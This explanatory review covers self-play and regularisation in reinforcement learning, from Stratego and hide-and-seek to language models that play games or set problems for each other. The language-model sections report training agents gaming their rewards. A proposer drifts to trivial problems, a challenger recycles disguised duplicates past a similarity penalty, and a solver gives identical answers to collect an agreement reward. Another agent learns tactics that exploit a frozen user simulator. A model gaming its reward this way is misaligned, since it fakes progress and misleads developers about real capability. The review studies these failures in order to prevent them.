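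Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. He had three weeks to look for weaknesses and received extra money for each win. This was a much harder test than AlphaStar's anonymous matches, but not as hard as training an attacker. KataGo was also far stronger than any human when Wang and colleagues found the ring attack.

Ataraxos also searches during play. It guesses the hidden pieces, plays each candidate move forward from those guesses, and makes one more regularised update to the current decision. Search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the trained policy, search lowered the rating to 1,733.

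The trained network is strong even without search. In Barrage Stratego, which uses eight pieces per player, it beat the world's top-ranked player by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. Pipeline PSRO had earlier beaten only programs that lost to intermediate players in this game. The two projects differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to regularisation alone, and DeepNash shows that a single learner can also be expensive to train. Ataraxos was cheap to train largely because its simulator runs millions of moves per second and it trained only on moves that were much better or worse than expected.

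### Self-play at scale

Some single learners go through a series of strategies without a league. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. They rewarded the agents only for staying hidden or for finding the hiders.

The hiders first learned to run away, and after about 25 million games they built shelters from boxes. The seekers then used ramps to climb in, so the hiders began locking the ramps. After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before the seekers could move.

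This progress depended on scale. With the standard settings, agents needed about 132 million games to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps. When Baker and colleagues cut the amount of data per update to a quarter or less, the agents never reached it. A small self-play run that stalls may therefore need larger batches rather than more kinds of opponent. Each new trick also used objects the agents were already moving, so it was easier to find by accident than a complete air attack in StarCraft II.

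The same approach has worked for driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, in which it controlled every vehicle. The policy used no human driving data, yet it outperformed earlier systems on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents. The developers randomly varied the vehicles' types and reward weights, so one network produced some of the variety in behaviour that a population would otherwise provide.

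Generals.io, a strategy game with hidden information and long matches, allows a more direct comparison with AlphaStar, though its units and controls are much simpler than StarCraft II's. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent by plain self-play for seven days on four GPUs, rewarding it only for winning. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a public ladder.

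### What regularisation cannot supply

A penalty that keeps an agent trying every action does not help it find a long sequence of actions. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) gives an example from a fighting game, in which one special attack requires the player to hold the attack button for 15 steps and then release it while moving. Three of the six actions press the button and two complete the move, so a random player succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁵ × 1/3, or about 0.001%.

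Only PPO with a fixed entropy bonus learned the attack, but it soon stopped using it. A stronger bonus may make such moves harder to keep, because the agent must hold the button for 15 steps and a single random release spoils the attack.

Training against saved opponents did not solve the problem either. The PFSP agents beat all the others head to head, but they almost never used the special attack. When McDonald and colleagues trained new opponents to exploit each agent, they found no significant difference between PFSP and PPO. They tuned the methods only roughly, so the results are weak evidence about which is best. But the results suggest that agents cannot learn a skill from a population if none of its members discovers it.

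Recorded games can help a single learner explore. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) start some training games from positions that competent players reached. This let regularised PPO solve games with much harder exploration on the same budget.

The method can bias the agent when information is hidden. If the recorded positions contain too many strong poker hands, for instance, the agent learns to play as if strong hands were more common than they are. Lanier and colleagues reduce this bias by giving the network an input that shows whether each game began normally or from a recording, and setting it to "normal" for real play.

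Regularisation also does not reliably lead players with shared interests to the better equilibrium. With a uniform reference policy, a strong penalty can push both hunters in a stag hunt from Stag to Hare, much as raised exploration did in Leonardos and Piliouras's example. In Tang and colleagues' version, with α = 1, a hunter whose partner always plays Stag would choose Stag only 73% of the time, too rarely to make Stag worthwhile for the partner.

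Ataraxos averages 24.65 out of 25 in two-player Hanabi when paired with a copy of itself. A high self-play score like this does not establish that one regularised learner is enough for cooperative games, because it gives little indication of how the agent would play with an unfamiliar partner.

### When to pay for a population

A developer should train a population only if a single learner, tuned and trained with the same total compute, still fails a test that other agents could help it pass. For example, the compute for a league of four learners is also enough for four separate runs with entropy coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Developers should keep saved copies even of a single learner, because they take little compute and can be used for testing and in some of its training games.

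In a two-player zero-sum game, the developer can decide whether one regularised learner is enough by training a new attacker against it. If attackers keep winning after the developer has tuned the penalty and trained the learner for longer, exploiters are worth trying. If the missing strategy takes thousands of coordinated steps, the developer should first look for human games, useful starting positions or a simpler set of actions. Exploiters become useful once they can find such strategies from their starting point, as AlphaStar's could by starting from the supervised agent.

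The case for a population is stronger if the agent must work with unfamiliar partners, because varied training partners give it experience that copies of itself may not.

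## Self-play between language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy gives the probability of each possible next token. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. Many then improve it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which requires a steady supply of suitable problems. Self-play can supply training material by having models play games against each other or by having one model set problems for another to solve. Most of the studies below used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of 2026, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

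### Models that play games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then its move, and training treats the whole text as one action. The only reward is the result of the game.

They then gave the model eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The average scores were:

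| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains were large only for the three base models. The other two models, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained 2 points or less. Self-play may therefore mostly teach base models to work through a question in an orderly way, which other training can also teach. The game results fit this explanation. Before training, the smallest base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against a Gemini model, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%. After self-play, it won 59.5% across six games, barely more than the 57.6% of an instruction-trained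 model without self-play.

Fixed opponents worked less well than self-play. Training against a random player collapsed, and training against a fixed Mistral or Gemini model helped at first and then levelled off. Liu and colleagues conclude that the learner was exploiting its opponent's habits, because its win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%. A learner that was really improving would also win more often, so the smaller gains on the reasoning tests are better evidence of exploitation.

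Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide a clearer test in *MARSHAL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, which is a cooperative game. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert scored 88 in that game when it moved first, compared with 75 for a self-play model. In Connect Four, which was new to both, the expert-trained model scored 20 and the self-play model scored 31. A model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored zero in all five other games, probably because it no longer produced valid moves in them.

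The MARSHAL model trained on all three games also did better on reasoning tests as part of a team. Its average rose from 72.5 to 76.0 in a system where copies debate each other, and from 79.1 to 82.2 in one where they cooperate. Yuan and colleagues argue that cooperative games prepare a model for cooperative systems. However, a model trained only on poker scored the same in the cooperative system as one trained only on Hanabi. The Hanabi scores come from games between copies of the same model, so they cannot reveal the private codes that Other-Play was designed to prevent.

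#### Reasoning that shrinks or repeats

Language models can stall in a way that game-playing networks cannot, because their written reasoning can deteriorate while they keep making legal moves. In SPIRAL, this happened when the advantage estimate ignored which side the model was playing. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe earns 0.4 on average and the second −0.4. With a single baseline of zero, a win gives either player an advantage of 1. Using a separate baseline for each role changes this to 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, which better reflects how well each played. Without separate baselines, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%.

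In other runs, the model keeps writing but repeats itself. *RAGEN* (2025), a study of agents that act over several turns, found that the agents' reasoning was varied at first but turned into fixed phrases. The spread of rewards and the policy's entropy often became unstable before the average reward fell, so both are useful early warnings.

Entropy can miss some collapses, however. Wang, Gui and colleagues, in *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe reasoning that still varies but has little to do with the question. If X is the question and Z the reasoning, the total variation splits into two parts:

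H(Z) = H(Z|X) + I(Z; X)

Variation in a model's reasoning has two parts. The first is the randomness that remains when the question stays the same, and the second is how much the reasoning depends on the question. The total can stay high while the second part falls towards zero. One simple check is to separate the reasoning from the questions and see whether a reader can match each piece to its question.

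### Models that set problems for each other

In the problem-setting loop, a proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it. A computer runs the program to find the correct output, and a solver tries to predict it. The solver earns a reward for being right, and the proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. If the solver succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts, the proposer earns 0.25. A single network often plays both roles with different prompts, as in Absolute Zero, a 2025 system that much later work builds on.

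When a single network both proposes and solves problems, it can drift towards easy ones. Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained a network this way in *PopuLoRA* and found that the programs it proposed became simpler on all four measures of complexity they used. By step 100, some programs only multiplied a number by three. The solver's success rate approached 100%, which looks like progress on a training curve. A likely cause is that the network loses a point as proposer if a complicated program fails to run, but earns a point as solver for every easy problem it gets right.

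#### Variety that is only apparent

A proposer can also repeat problems while appearing to vary them. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Zero, in which a challenger and a solver start from the same model and take turns training. R-Zero has no program to check answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The challenger's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers match that answer, and the challenger is penalized for questions that share too many words with others in the same batch.

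With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 after five. The penalty for repetition fell throughout, which suggested growing variety. But when GPT-4o compared new questions with earlier ones, it judged 71% to be duplicates at first and 84% later. The penalty missed these duplicates because it compared questions only within a batch, so the challenger could return to old ones, and because it compared wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits looked different from the same puzzle about cars and their wheels.

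R-Diverse translates each question into a short program that would solve it, compares the programs, and keeps a record of all earlier questions. The penalty for resembling earlier questions is

½ · max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

A question with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.45 therefore loses 0.3, a large share of the 0.5 that a question of ideal difficulty earns. With these changes, the score kept rising for five rounds and reached 52.6. Removing the record of earlier questions lowered it by 3.0 points, and comparing wording instead of programs lowered it by 2.1. The record discourages cycling through the same questions, much as a pool of saved opponents discourages cycling through the same strategies. But GPT-4o still judged 53% of R-Diverse's later questions to be duplicates.

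#### Problems without a correct answer

In a game, the rules decide who has won. A proposer, by contrast, can write a problem that has no fixed answer, such as a program whose output changes each time it runs. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested a gate that admits a program to training only if it runs and gives the same output twice. They also varied the solver's reward, which depended either on the correct output or on how many of 16 attempts gave the same answer. The final accuracies were:

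| Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Simple test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Correct output | Off | Below 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | Off | Below 1% | 18–38% |
| (Before training) | | 14% | 53% |

Under the agreement reward, 16 identical wrong answers earn 1 each, while 10 correct answers out of 16 earn only 0.625 each. Without the gate, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Rewarding correct outputs did not prevent collapse in the Python runs either, because the training data filled up with programs that have no stable output. In the simple test language, where every accepted program has exactly one output, the solver did not collapse as long as its reward depended on the correct output. A strict gate therefore matters most when the proposer can write ambiguous problems.

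Pu and colleagues found that the gate, which filters out faulty programs, had to be almost perfect. When it let 5% of them through, the training gap between agreement and accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, although test accuracy hardly changed. As the share let through rose from 20% to 40%, accuracy on predicting outputs fell from 65% to 0.4%. The average over several kinds of test still looked normal at 40%, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the drop.

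Giving only the proposer access to the correct outputs can even harm training. In Python, it made training collapse sooner when there was no gate and the solver had an agreement reward. Pu and colleagues suggest that the proposer wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver could learn to agree more quickly. The effect may not be general, because in the simple test language the same setup ended at 38%, compared with 18% when neither side had the correct outputs.

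A strict gate prevents collapse but not stagnation. In the stable runs, new problems drove learning for about 160 steps, and stored ones for another 280. After that, the solver stopped improving, and fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered training. Loosening the gate at step 150 made things worse. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems, which would also help if the proposer has stopped exploring.

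### Tactics that work on one partner

To train an agent that talks to people, developers often use another language model to play the user. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained this way do badly with other simulators and with real users, a problem they call simulator collapse. A language model tends to repeat its most typical reply, so the agent learns whatever works on that reply. For example, if the simulated customer nearly always gives in at the second request, the agent learns to ask twice.

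This is the overfitting that cross-play revealed in laser tag, except that here the partner never learns. Yu and colleagues tried two remedies on three conversation benchmarks. One has the simulator list several possible replies with their probabilities and then samples from them, which raised success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9%. The other trains the agent together with a population of simulators that also learn, which brought the gain to up to 14%. A study with real users showed similar gains.

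The first remedy is the natural one to try first because it needs no extra training. Improving the single simulator may also help. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a dedicated simulator, then freezes it while the agent learns. An agent trained this way still needs testing with users unlike the simulator.

### Populations of adapters

A population of full language models takes a lot of memory. PopuLoRA avoids this with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a shared, frozen model. An adapter changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin ones. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, an adapter of rank 32 (the size used in PopuLoRA) has 2 × 4,000 × 32 = 256,000 weights, compared with 16 million in the full matrix.

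Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained four teachers, which set programming problems, and four students, which solved them. A form of PFSP paired teachers and students with similar ratings. A teacher's reward rose as its student failed more often, but was zero if the student never succeeded, so teachers got no reward for impossible problems. Every ten steps, the researchers replaced the weakest teacher and the weakest student, each with an altered copy of a strong adapter or a mixture of two, much as in PBT.

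Problems became harder throughout the 200 steps, and the lead alternated between teachers and students. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the eight adapters averaged 27.0%, compared with 17.3% for a single network that played both roles. On seven mathematics tests they averaged 38.2%, compared with 34.1%. Training took only 1.31 times as long, because all the adapters share the computation of the frozen model.

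The comparison gave each adapter as much training as the single network, so the population received about eight times as much in total. One teacher paired with one student also avoided the drift to easy problems and beat the single network on most tests. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the two roles mattered most. Replacement may have been too frequent, since new adapters needed 10 to 20 steps to recover their parents' performance but the next replacement came after 10.

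#### What carries over from AlphaStar

The pretrained model has the same role as AlphaStar's supervised agent. It has learned many human approaches to problems, and every learner can start from it. But the supervised agent had learned from humans playing the game it would later train on, while a pretrained model may know little about a new task.

Frozen players take little storage if each is saved as an adapter. AlphaStar's league created almost 900 frozen players. If an adapter takes 50 megabytes, 900 of them take 45 gigabytes, about as much as three full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. Saved teachers could keep setting old kinds of problems for current students, and saved user simulators could keep presenting old kinds of behavior to an agent that talks to users.

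Resetting an exploiter would be just as simple. The developer could save its adapter, replace it with a new one, and let the exploiter search again. A new adapter normally starts with one of its two matrices at zero, so the model behaves exactly as the pretrained one does. PopuLoRA has no exploiters, and its replacements are derived from strong current adapters, so they keep learned behaviors that an AlphaStar exploiter would lose in a reset.

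### Resetting the reference policy

Long reinforcement learning runs on a single language model use another kind of reset. Many include a KL penalty towards a reference policy, usually the model as it was before the run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run in which the score on Codeforces programming problems suddenly dropped. In other cases, progress stopped while the distance from the reference rose sharply. The remedy was to make the current policy the new reference and clear the optimiser's stored state. ProRL, NVIDIA's 2025 method for prolonged training, also resets the reference. This kind of reset leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so the model keeps both its skills and its habits.

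The penalty explains why a reset can restart progress. With a penalty of strength β, training settles where each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward / β), as in Diplodocus's search. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.5. Accuracy settles at 7%, because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the reward. If the reference is then reset to the settled policy, further training raises accuracy to 36%. A second reset raises it to 80% and a third to 97%. DeepNash's training moved its reference in the same way.

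A penalty a quarter as strong would also settle at 97%, without any resets. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why training with the weaker penalty can be much slower. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 17%, a fairly good answer earns 0.9 and has a probability of 50%, and many wrong answers, which earn 0, share the remaining 33%. The average reward is 0.62. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per answer, a gradient step changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is 0.17 × 0.38 = 0.065 for the best answer and 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 for the fairly good one. The average reward rises, but the best answer becomes slightly less likely.

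Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems, the best answer starts with a probability of at least one in six, then becomes exponentially rare before training recovers it, even with exact gradients. They call this coverage collapse. A fixed penalty doesn't prevent it, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to end up close to optimal. With resets, each stage can use a penalty strong enough to keep the best answer from becoming rare, and the stages together still reach the optimum. The guarantee for resets covers only models whose learned features stay fixed during training.

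Experiments partly support the theory. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference with keeping the original reference and weakening the penalty at each stage. In theory, both methods converge to the same policy at every stage. In practice, weakening the penalty worked better than keeping it constant, but resets worked better than either. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), performance fell substantially without resets, but that test also removed the KL penalty, so it does not show how much each change contributed to the drop. *Scaling Up RL* likewise does not separate the effect of the new reference from that of the cleared optimiser.

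Resets do not keep a run improving indefinitely. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps, and the model then stopped improving or began to get worse.

Each reset also removes the penalty's link to the original model, which is a drawback if the penalty was meant to preserve human conventions, as it was for Diplodocus in Diplomacy. A developer can keep both benefits by keeping the penalty towards the original model and adding a second one towards a recent copy, as TStarBot-X did.
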